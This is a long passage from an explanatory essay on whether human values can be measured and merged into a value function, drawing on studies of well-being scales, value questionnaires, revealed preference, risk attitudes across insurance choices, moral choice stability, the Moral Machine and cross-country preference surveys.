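People who cannot state their weights may still be able to say how well their lives are going. Well-being surveys typically ask people to rate their satisfaction with life on a numerical scale and to report circumstances such as income, health and employment. A regression then estimates how much each circumstance adds to the rating, and the ratio of two estimates gives the trade-off between those circumstances. Economists have used such ratios to put a price on clean air and on the life of a relative.

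This works only if people use the scale in comparable ways. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, model the differences with two numbers per person:

r = a + bw

Here r is the person's rating and w is the average rating people would give in the same situation. The *shifter*, a, moves all of a person's ratings up or down, and the *stretcher*, b, spreads them out or squeezes them together.

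We can't find a and b from the well-being ratings alone, because a high rating may come from a happy life or from a habit of giving high ratings. Benjamin and colleagues therefore added *calibration questions*, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Nine were visual and asked, for example, how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is. The other nine were vignettes, which asked respondents to rate a described situation, such as having a good or bad memory.

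Suppose the average ratings of three circles are 50, 60 and 70. Ann rates them 45, 60 and 75, so her stretcher is 1.5. Ben rates them 55, 60 and 65, so his is 0.5. If Ann then rates her satisfaction with life at 75 and Ben rates his at 65, both ratings correspond to 70 on the common scale. Ann's raw rating is higher only because she uses more of the scale.

The survey ran in 2022 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 3,358 respondents passed the quality checks. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 95% of people have a stretcher between 0.4 and 1.6, a range that includes both Ann and Ben. People who rated the visual questions higher also rated their own well-being slightly higher (correlation 0.12). The darkness of a circle has nothing to do with happiness, so this suggests that some people tend to give high numbers whatever the question. The correlation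 was 0.39 for the vignettes, but respondents may have filled in details the vignettes left out from their own lives, which would inflate it.

As a check, respondents rated their own height from 0 to 100 and also gave it in feet and inches. With both measures standardised, a perfect match would give a regression coefficient of 1. Correcting for scale use and response error raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight.

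The correction had little effect on which circumstances were associated with life satisfaction, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. It also cut the estimated inequality in well-being by more than half, although roughly four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error in the answers.

The correction is too noisy to use on individuals. Even 18 calibration questions leave a lot of error in the estimate of a person's stretcher, and the correction divides by that estimate, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and other statistics of the whole sample instead. General habits also account for only about three fifths of the differences in scale use, and the rest depend on the question's topic. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, called the method a major innovation but asked for more diverse and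 reliable samples.

Respondents can differ in ways that a shifter and a stretcher do not capture. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few prominent numbers on the scale, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does so. As a result, researchers have underestimated how much education and income contribute to life satisfaction.

The steps of the scale may also be unequal, so that going from 4 to 5 takes a smaller improvement than going from 8 to 9. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) tests how much this matters by replicating more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Mildly unequal steps rarely change whether something appears good or bad for people, but they make the relative sizes of effects unreliable. Errors in relative size are more damaging for merging value functions, because the relative sizes are the trade-offs.

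### Value questionnaires and measurement invariance

Psychologists who study values usually ask about broad goals instead of particular outcomes. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, the most common model in cross-cultural work is Shalom Schwartz's. Its current version has 19 values, including achievement, tradition and concern for nature, arranged in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read sentences such as "Obeying all the laws is important to her" and rate from 1 to 6 how much the person described is like them.

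The result is a score for the importance of each value, which is not yet a value function over outcomes. The scores could serve as the weights in a sum like that of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, but someone would still have to say how well each outcome serves each value. People would also have to mean the same thing by each value. Researchers test for this with *measurement invariance*, which concerns whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. They model each answer as

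answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + error

where the loading is how strongly the answer responds to the value. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | Using the same model in each group |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing how values relate to other things |
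| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing average scores |

Suppose people in two countries care equally about obeying rules, but the sentence about laws sounds milder in one country's language. More people there will agree with it, which raises its intercept in that country. Without scalar invariance, a researcher could mistake the effect of the translation for a difference in values.

Value surveys often fail to reach scalar invariance. In earlier studies of the European Social Survey's 21-question version, researchers could separate only seven of the ten values then in the theory, and these seven reached metric but not scalar invariance. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested a newer questionnaire on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. Almost all the values reached metric invariance, but none of the four broad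 groups of values reached scalar invariance.

The problem extends well beyond research on values. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2023) found 929 comparisons of groups or time points in psychology articles with open data. The original researchers had tested only 4% for invariance. Maassen and colleagues ran 174 new tests. The measures reached scalar invariance in 26% of these tests and failed completely in 58%.

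How bad this is depends partly on how strict the test is. In data from eight countries, 10 of Schwartz's 19 values passed an exact scalar test. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed the same data with a test that allows small differences between countries, and all 19 passed. The OECD's *Invariance analyses in large-scale studies* describes the usual scalar standard as overly restrictive.

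Researchers also disagree about what a failure means. *The Index of Emancipative Values* criticizes the measurement model behind a World Values Survey index of support for personal freedom. *Non-invariance an overstated problem with misconceived causes* argues that much of the failure has an arithmetic cause. If most people in one country choose answers near the top of the scale, those answers have little room to vary, so the correlations between questions will differ from those in a country with middling answers. This could happen even if everyone understood the questions the same way. But when answers crowd at one end of the scale, they also hide real differences in how strongly people hold a view, which would still be a problem for anyone who wanted to add the scores.

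Passing the test does not guarantee comparable scores either. If people in one country habitually rate every question about a value half a point higher, all the intercepts move together, and the result looks the same as if they cared more about the value. Researchers often subtract each person's average over all the questions, which removes the effect of this habit but also removes real differences in how much people care overall. The scores then show what Ann and Ben each prioritize, but not whether Ann cares more than Ben.

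### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists call survey answers *stated preferences*, in contrast to the preferences revealed by choices. The main advantage of surveys is that they can cover cases where there are no choices to study. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, another 2023 paper by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, notes that researchers have used well-being ratings to learn about preferences in such cases. Public goods like clean air are often an example, because nobody can buy them separately.

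Surveys also avoid some of the problems of inferring values from behaviour. Fuel use and travel time rose and fell together on the simulated Shanghai roads, but a survey could separate them by offering a slow route that saves fuel and a fast one that wastes it. It could also state the travel times, so that Ann's false belief about the quiet route would not be mistaken for a preference for quiet. The wording of a question can also specify whether the answer should record choice, welfare or moral judgment. This control is imperfect. In the kidney interviews, some participants wanted to know more about the patients, and people who guess at missing details are no longer answering the same question.

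The main weakness of surveys is that respondents have nothing at stake in their answers. People often say they would pay more for something, such as cleaner air, than they do pay when someone asks for the money. If everyone overstated everything by the same proportion, the trade-offs would stay the same, but people probably exaggerate more about things that make them look generous, which would give those things too much weight. Telling respondents that their answers will decide a policy would raise the stakes, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate in favour of the result they want.

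Where people also make real choices, researchers can compare those choices with survey answers. They could fit weights to Ann's answers about hypothetical routes and see whether the weights predict how she drives to work. A mismatch would not show whether the weights or her driving misrepresented her values, since her driving may reflect habit or mistakes. Researchers cannot do even this check for kidney allocation, because members of the public never make the decision.

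## Whether one person's value function holds across contexts

Checking Ann's survey answers against her drives to work makes sense only if the same value function guides both. Anyone who infers a value function in one *context* and applies it in another makes the same assumption. Context here means the domain, wording or time of a choice, as opposed to the outcomes and probabilities at stake. Economists have tested this assumption using purchases and insurance policies, and other researchers have tested it by asking people the same question again a few days later.

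### The generalised axiom of revealed preference

Before comparing contexts, we can ask whether any value function at all would explain what a person buys in one of them. Suppose Ann spends $9 on fruit in each of two weeks:

| Week | Apple | Pear | Ann buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 1 pear | $6 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 4 pears | $6 |

In week 1 she could have bought week 2's basket and had $3 left for more fruit, so she seems to prefer the basket with more apples. In week 2 she could have bought that basket, again with $3 left, but she didn't. No value function that assigns more fruit a higher value fits both purchases. If she had bought the pears in week 1 and the apples in week 2, she would have spent $6 each time when the other basket cost $9, so her purchases wouldn't have contradicted each other.

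The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of purchases. If someone's purchases show that they find basket x at least as good as basket y, then x must not have cost less than y when they bought y. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function explains all of them.

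Hardly anyone satisfies GARP perfectly over many purchases, so economists measure how close people come. Afriat's index is the largest fraction of their budgets that people could keep with no contradiction left among their choices. If Ann had only $6 each week instead of $9, the other basket would have used up all her money, and she might have been indifferent between the two. Her score is therefore 6/9, or 0.67, where 1 is perfect.

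*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports results of the test for 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed each round. The computer paid out only one account, chosen at random with equal odds, so participants were choosing among lotteries. Their average score was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment with 50 rounds. Among the Dutch participants, older people scored about 0.05 lower than younger ones, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth.

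These scores are fairly high, but GARP is easy to satisfy. A participant who put every point into the first account, even when the second was cheaper, would get a perfect score, since the choices fit someone who values only the first account. But the two accounts had the same chance of paying out, so it shouldn't matter which one is called the first. To test this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and scored the enlarged set. The average fell to 0.733. (Adding choices can't raise a score, but someone who ignored the labels and never put fewer points into the cheaper account would lose little.) Many participants' choices were therefore consistent with some ranking, but not with one that depended only on the money.

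A high score also doesn't show whether a person would rank things the same way in another context. If Ann's values depend on her mood, and her mood is steady within each session but changes between sessions, she can satisfy GARP every time and still rank things differently from one session to the next. GARP also guarantees only an ordinal ranking, which is not enough for a merged function.

Even how consistently a person chooses varies with the setting. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's supermarket purchases with the risky choices they made in an experiment, and found no correlation between the two consistency scores. Scores from different experimental tasks were moderately correlated. This complicates inverse reinforcement learning, where an analyst has to assume a value of β, the consistency with which a person chooses.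 Afriat's index, the consistency score used here, isn't β, but if people who choose consistently in a shop may choose erratically among gambles, an analyst can't safely apply an estimate of β from one setting to the other.

### Risk attitudes across insurance policies

Choices about risk provide a sharper test because expected utility theory makes a specific prediction about them. In the standard economic model, a person has a single utility function over wealth, and its curvature determines how much they will pay to avoid a risk. In this model, a $500 loss is equally bad whether it comes from a burst pipe or a car accident.

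Insurance deductibles make the prediction testable. A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, and a lower one costs more per year. Suppose Ann pays an extra $50 a year to lower the deductible on her home from $1,000 to $500, and her chance of a claim is 5%. She saves $25 on average, so she pays $25 more than she expects to get back in order to reduce her risk. She then refuses the same offer on her car, where the chance of a claim is 8% and the average saving is $40. If she prefers more money to less, any utility function over wealth that makes the offer worth taking at 5% also makes it worth taking at 8%, so no single function explains both choices.

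Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, tested whether real households showed the same risk preferences when choosing deductibles for car and home insurance. They rejected the hypothesis that these preferences were stable. Many households were more averse to risk when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars.

The test assumes that households know their own chances of a claim, so a false belief about burst pipes could be misread as extra caution. The result held under several changes to the model, but Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues argued a year later that any test of complete consistency also tests the assumptions needed to carry it out.

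Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, therefore asked for less. They studied employees of Alcoa, an American aluminium company that introduced a new set of benefits in 2004, so that many workers had to choose afresh. The workers chose how much cover to buy for health, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability. They also chose how much of their pension savings to put into safe funds. For each decision the researchers ranked the 12,752 workers by how much risk they took, and then checked whether the same people came out as cautious each time:

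| Pair of decisions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drugs | 0.40 |
| Health and dental care | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.23 |
| Pension savings and any of the insurance choices | 0.03 to 0.06 |

The average correlation fell only slightly when Einav and colleagues controlled for the illness and disability that workers could expect and for what then happened to them. Poor health, which might lead people to buy more of every kind of cover whatever their attitude to risk, therefore seems to explain little of the pattern. A worker's other insurance choices also predicted a given choice about four times as well as a rich set of demographic facts did. So there is a common component in how people insure themselves, although it barely extends to how they invest. The link with investment was somewhat stronger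 among workers who were older, better paid or more attentive to their pensions. These workers may have more unified preferences, or they may make fewer mistakes in acting on them.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how many workers made choices that a single degree of risk aversion could explain. Each choice is compatible with a range of degrees, so a worker counts as consistent if the ranges overlap. Suppose Ann's health cover fits anything from 2 to 5 on a scale of risk aversion and her dental cover fits anything from 4 to 8. She counts as consistent because any degree from 4 to 5 explains both choices. She would be inconsistent if her health cover fit only 2 to 3.

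The model also has an adjustable parameter for each kind of decision, which is the same for every worker. These parameters allow for errors that people in general may make, such as exaggerating dental bills or underestimating the chance of disability. If exaggeration makes everyone buy too much dental cover, Ben's true range for dental care might be 2 to 6, which would make his choices consistent. With the parameters set to fit as many workers as possible, about 30% were consistent across all six decisions. With no adjustment, between 5% and 8% were (the paper's text and table give different figures). Adjusting only the parameter for pension savings raised this to 28%.

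The 30% may overstate consistency, because about 5% of workers took the least risky option every time, and suitable parameters can always make such choices look consistent. The estimate rises to 38% for the five insurance choices alone, but 26% of workers took the safest option in all five. MIT News reported a comment on the study that the 30% could equally well mean that many risk preferences are specific to their context.

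### Equal levels and equal ranks

The two insurance studies seem to disagree because they test different claims. Barseghyan and colleagues tested whether a person has the same *level* of risk aversion in each context, while Einav and colleagues mostly tested whether a person keeps the same *rank* relative to other people. If everyone were exactly twice as cautious about their home as about their car, each person's level would change between the two contexts but their rank would stay the same.

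Ranking people by caution is enough to predict who will buy the most insurance. To use a merged function, we also need to know how cautious each person is, because we have to weigh Ann's dislike of a risk against the cost of removing it. We can't decide whether to spend the money just from knowing that she is more cautious than Ben. Adjustments like those in the Alcoa study could in principle correct the levels of caution, if everyone's caution shifts by the same amount between contexts. But the adjustments were chosen to make people consistent, so they don't show whether Ann's true level is the one she shows with her home, the one she shows with her car, or something in between.

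Ranks are not always stable either. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' choices in three kinds of property insurance and two kinds of liability insurance. Households kept their rank between contexts with stakes of a similar size, but not between contexts with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this. Public policy often involves stakes far larger than a deductible, and the small choices that researchers can easily observe seem least informative about stakes that large.

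Some economists assume stability because it is useful. *Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016) inferred preferences from three deductible choices per household. The choices alone gave only a range of possible values, and assuming that preferences were the same in all three contexts narrowed it. The paper used a broader model than expected utility, so its assumption isn't the one that the 2011 study rejected, but the narrower range is still reliable only if the assumption is true.

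### Surveys and games as measures of risk preference

Psychologists have compared a much wider range of risks. Their measures come in three kinds: questions about how willing people are to take risks, questions about how often they do risky things such as gambling, and behavioural tasks, in which people choose between lotteries or play a game for money. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave people 39 such measures and looked for factors that explained the pattern of answers. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences*, a general factor captured 61% of the variance that the model explained, and seven specific factors, including health, traffic and recreation, captured the rest. Among 109 participants who retook the measures six months later, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85.

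This looks like a stable attitude to risk with local variations. But *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* reports that Frey and colleagues also found a substantial gap between what people said about themselves and what they did in behavioural tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (2025) found a similar divide across 358 measures. Self-reports were nearly as stable over time as reports of personality, but behavioural tasks were considerably less stable.

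Low correlations between games may come from noisy measurement rather than a change in values. If two games each have a correlation of only 0.5 between a person's first and repeat results, they can't be expected to correlate at more than about 0.5 with each other, even if they measure exactly the same preference. But self-reports can make people look more consistent than they are, because someone who habitually gives high numbers will appear willing to take every kind of risk, both now and six months later. Einav and colleagues raised this worry about surveys of risk, which is one reason they preferred to study real choices.

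In this case, choices made with money at stake are less repeatable than survey answers, though economists usually consider such choices better evidence of what people value. An analyst who wants a value function that will still hold next month therefore has some reason to prefer the survey, but its repeatability doesn't show that it correctly predicts what people would choose.

### Moral choices over time

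Repeating the same question avoids having to argue, as the insurance researchers did, that outcomes in different contexts are comparable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients switched from left to right and their features listed in a new order. The researchers analysed 19 participants in a first study and 52 in a second.

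In the second study, participants gave their usual answer over 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient. On the three controversial pairs, they gave a different answer 12–14% of the time. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer at least once on at least one of the six pairs.

People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. The best predictor of these answers was how close the two patients were in value, according to weights fitted to all of that person's answers. We would expect this from somebody with a fixed value function who chooses a little randomly. In the Bradley–Terry model, when β times the gap in value is 1.4, a person picks the patient they value more only 80% of the time, even though their values don't change.

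To look for changes in the values themselves, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and measured how often two models would choose the same patient. In the second study, linear models from different sessions of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 78%. A person's values in one session therefore seem only slightly closer to their own values in another session than to someone else's.

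That comparison exaggerates the instability. The models compared between people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while each single-session model was trained on at most 60 answers and was less accurate as a result. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error. Models from different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on only 89% of pairs, so agreement between a real person's sessions was about seven percentage points lower than the method alone would produce. Random choices could account for some of that difference.

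*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight features per patient and up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Six pairs appeared twice in each session. *Response stability* is how often a participant chose the patient they favoured overall in a pair, so someone who picks patient A in eight presentations out of ten has a stability of 0.8. On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed least when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

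The second measure, *model stability*, compares models fitted to different sessions and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their model stability is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Pure randomness wouldn't produce a decline, so at least some people seem to have changed how they decide.

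Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each measure. The 147 who were stable on both relied more and more on the feature they thought most important. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and changing how much each one mattered. Participants' choices alone don't show whether the first pattern came from reflection, as people worked out what they cared about, or from fatigue, as they stopped reading the rest of the description.

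Instability makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was only 5 points, but this model did worse for every group. Part of the extra error is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably predict someone who answers the same question both ways. But for the least stable group, models trained on one session also got worse as participants answered more questions, in three of the four sessions tested, and more data from the first session wouldn't fix that.

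These changes occurred within about two weeks, in people deciding about imaginary patients. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. They also ask which preference an AI system should follow when a person's preferences change. They argue that this depends on the reason for the change, and that a system should take account of a new moral view but ignore a lapse of attention.

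### Putting the context into the outcome

One reply to any evidence of inconsistency is that the researcher has described the outcomes too coarsely. The philosopher John Broome examines this reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when he has to choose between staying at home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

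Maurice's seemingly circular preferences become consistent if we count staying at home after turning down the mountains, which involves cowardice, as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. His ranking, from best to worst, is then: home without cowardice, Rome, mountains, home with cowardice. The same kind of distinction makes the Allais choices consistent. Winning nothing after giving up a certain $2,400 may be worse than winning nothing when no certain prize was on offer, and a utility function can assign different numbers to the two. Ann could likewise say that a burst pipe disrupts her life in a way that a dented car doesn't, even if the bills are the same.

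But this works for any choices. A person can violate transitivity or independence only if the same outcome appears in more than one choice, and no outcome does if "home, when Rome was the alternative" always differs from "home, when the mountains were the alternative". Even someone who chose by rolling dice would then satisfy the axioms. We could still write down their value function, but it would need a new entry for every new choice, so we couldn't use it to predict what they will choose next.

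Broome therefore lets us treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is plausibly such a difference, but the side of the screen on which a patient appears and the label on an account are not, so people whose choices depend on them are still inconsistent. The date by itself is also no reason to give a kidney to somebody else, so people who change their answer between Monday and Tuesday are inconsistent too.

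An analyst can hardly apply this limit without judging what is worth caring about, for example, whether regret is a real harm in the Allais choices. Redescription therefore depends on normative assumptions, as inferring values from behaviour does.

The finer descriptions also make part of Maurice's ranking unobservable. He now ranks staying home without cowardice above staying home with cowardice, but he can never choose between them, because whether staying home is cowardly depends on what else is on offer. An analyst can only ask him about the comparison or infer it from the rest of his ranking.

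### Combining one person's conflicting preferences

If some conflicts remain after every legitimate redescription, we could try to merge the person's preferences. Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to do this in *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019), a plan for turning one human's preferences into a utility function. He starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons a person makes in a mental model of a situation that leaves most of the world in the background. When Ann pictures a flooded kitchen and winces, she has a partial preference about floods, even if she isn't thinking about her savings or her car.

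These preferences are often contradictory, and they cover only the situations that Ann has thought about. Armstrong would extend them to other situations, put them on a common scale and add them up, giving more weight to those she holds more strongly. Her *meta-preferences*, or preferences about her own preferences, can change the weights. If Ann wishes she were less anxious about floods, the preferences that come from that anxiety would count for less. Armstrong treats preferences about what sort of person to be separately from preferences about the world. He aims for a utility function that is good enough, because he doubts that there is one true utility function to find.

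The sum has the same form as the utilitarian sum over people, with Ann's partial preferences in place of the individuals, and so it raises the problem of units inside a single person. Suppose that she judges kidney patients by years of life gained on Monday and by number of dependents on Friday:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents | Plain sum | Rescaled, equal weights | Rescaled, three quarters to Friday |
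|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Y | 16 | 1 | 17 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Z | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The same answers from the same person can put X, Y or Z first, depending on how we combine them. Adding the raw numbers puts X first, but only because there are more years than dependents to count. Rescaling each judgment to run from 0 to 1 puts Y first. If we then give Friday's judgments three times the weight of Monday's, perhaps because she had longer to think, Z comes first.

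The designer has to choose among these procedures, and Ann's meta-preferences can determine only part of that choice. The designer must still decide which of her passing thoughts count as preferences, which hypothetical questions to ask her, and how to extend her answers to situations she has never imagined. Her meta-preferences may also conflict. On Monday she may want her considered judgment to prevail, but by Friday she may think it overrides her better instincts. If she dislikes the finished function, the designer must decide whether to add her dislike to the sum as one more preference or start again.

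## Whether different people share a value function

People whose own choices shift from week to week will not match one another perfectly, but their value functions could still be similar. The strictest test is whether a single function can explain all of everyone's choices. Economists can check this with the same tool they use on one person.

### One utility function for many shoppers

GARP, the condition that purchases must meet to fit some utility function, does not depend on who made the purchases, so we can pool many people's purchases and test them as if one person had made them all. Suppose the two fruit purchases that were inconsistent when Ann made both are now split between two people. Ann buys four apples and a pear in week 1, and Ben buys an apple and four pears in week 2. Neither person is inconsistent alone, but each spends $9 when the other's basket would cost $6, so no single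 function that gives more fruit a higher value fits them both.

If one function can't fit everyone, several might. Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, look for the smallest number of *types*, groups of people whose pooled purchases satisfy GARP. Hundreds of people can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so the method bounds the number. Any division into such groups gives an upper bound. For example, we could take people one at a time, put each into the first group they don't contradict, and start a new group when there is none. For a lower bound, we could look for people who all contradict one another. Four such people need four types, because no two of them can share one.

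People don't share a single utility function even for milk. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, describes Crawford and Pendakur's study of 500 Danish households buying different kinds of milk. No single utility function explains the choices of more than two thirds of the households, but Crawford and Pendakur found that four or five types were enough to explain all 500 observations.

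Even this count may be too high, because the method treats every mistake as a genuine preference. A household that picks up the wrong carton may end up needing a type of its own. Liang instead chooses the number of types, k, that minimises

k + λεₖ

where εₖ is the number of observations that k types leave unexplained and λ is the penalty for each one. A new type is worth adding only if it explains more than 1/λ further observations. The fifth type in the milk data explains only eight, so an analyst who requires at least ten would drop it and treat those eight purchases as errors.

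The count can also be too low, because GARP detects a difference in taste only when people's budgets allow their choices to show it. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears cost $1. Ann has $9 and buys four apples and a pear, while Ben has $30 and buys thirty pears. Their tastes look very different, but Ann couldn't have afforded Ben's basket, so her choice doesn't show whether she prefers her own. A single value function fits both purchases, since the same person could buy mostly apples on a small budget and only pears on a large one.

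Other conflicts appear only when a third person joins. Suppose Ann, Ben and their friend Cara each buy one piece of fruit at different prices:

| Shopper | Apple | Pear | Plum | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $2 | $1 | $3 | Apple |
| Ben | $3 | $2 | $1 | Pear |
| Cara | $1 | $3 | $2 | Plum |

Ann bought an apple when a pear was cheaper, Ben bought a pear when a plum was cheaper, and Cara bought a plum when an apple was cheaper. Any two of them could share a value function, but all three can't, because it would have to rank apple above pear, pear above plum and plum above apple. We therefore need two types of shopper, each with its own value function, and any one of the three could be the one placed alone. So the number of types can be well defined even when it is unclear who belongs to which.

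Such conflicts are common. In *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, Seror (2025) analysed 26 months of grocery purchases by 480 American households. He repeatedly drew random purchases from each household's record and sorted the households into groups that satisfied GARP. On average, two households were compatible 99% of the time but landed in the same group only 37% of the time.

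Seror also used a similar consistency test on 686 people choosing between lotteries. The gap between the two percentages was 38 points with one choice per person and 94 points with ten. With ten choices, therefore, two people can have landed in the same group at most 6% of the time. The Danish data contained only one observation per household, which may be partly why so few types could explain them.

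These percentages depend partly on the size of the sample. In a larger sample, each group has more members whom a new household could contradict, so the same two households would probably be grouped together less often in a sample of 5,000. Seror warns that the figure for any particular pair also depends on the sorting rule, although the overall gap is stable across the rules he tried. His method also assumes that each person's preferences stay the same, so people who change their minds may look as if they disagree with others.

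Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that people share a value function in the sense needed for merging. The tests compare what people want for themselves, and two households of the same type can still conflict, since both may want the last carton of milk. We also need to know how people value what happens to others.

### Moral choices in different countries

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The groups varied in size, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were humans or pets. The scenes also varied in whether people were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and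 territories.

Awad and colleagues estimated how much each factor changed the probability that visitors would spare a character. For instance, the probability was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

The researchers then used an algorithm to group the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the similarity of their average preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. Respondents in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a weaker preference for sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster, made up largely of Latin American countries and countries with some French influence, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women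 and fit people.

Most of these differences are in strength, and the clusters lean the same way on the main factors. But people who lean the same way on every factor can still make opposite choices when the factors conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben both value any life at 1 and add a bonus for youth, 1.5 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. If the car can spare either one child or two old people, both value the old people at 2 in total. Ann values the child at 2.5, so she spares the child. Ben values the child at 1.5, so he spares the old people.

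The averages also don't show how far individuals agree. A difference of 0.49 means that visitors spared the young in about three quarters of the choices between young and old. This could happen if nearly everyone leans towards the young but sometimes lets another factor decide, or if three quarters of people always spare the young and the rest always spare the old. In the second case, a large minority has the opposite preference to the majority.

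Visitors to the site also chose to take part, and they were disproportionately young, male and educated. The averages are therefore a poor estimate of what a country's whole population thinks, though comparisons between countries are less affected if the bias is similar everywhere.

### Variation within and between countries

The Global Preference Survey addresses both problems by measuring individuals in representative national samples, with 80,000 people in 76 countries. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The survey measured six traits: patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and the tendencies to return favours and to punish unfairness. People answered hypothetical questions, such as how much of an unexpected sum they would give to charity, and rated themselves on numerical scales. The researchers had chosen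 the questions that best predicted what people did in experiments with real money.

Average scores differ substantially between countries, but individuals differ much more. A person's country accounts for only about 7–14% of the variation, depending on the trait, and the rest lies within countries. The average squared difference between two people from the same country is therefore about 86–93% of that between two people picked at random from the whole sample.

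Some of the variation within countries must be measurement error, because people answer carelessly or would answer differently on another day. Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variation in a trait and half of the remaining 90% is error. Country then accounts for 10 of the 55 points of real variation, or 18%. It would account for half of the real variation only if 80 of the 90 points were error. But translation and answering habits may exaggerate the differences between countries, which would make country's true share smaller.

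An AI system or a government that replaced one universal value function with one per country would therefore capture only a small part of how people differ on these traits. Finer groupings don't necessarily capture much more. In Seror's grocery data, family size was the demographic characteristic most reliably linked to what households bought, but standard demographics accounted for only a modest part of the differences.

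### Reward functions from a cooking game

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) offers a more direct comparison because it infers a reward function for each group from its members' behavior. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults living in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to be more generous.

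Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs had separate kitchens, and each got 10 points for every onion soup they delivered within 60 seconds. Each soup took three onions. In the first round, the participant had a short walk to the onions. The other chef, secretly a computer program, had a long walk and kept asking for help. The participant could leave an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this took time away from making soup.

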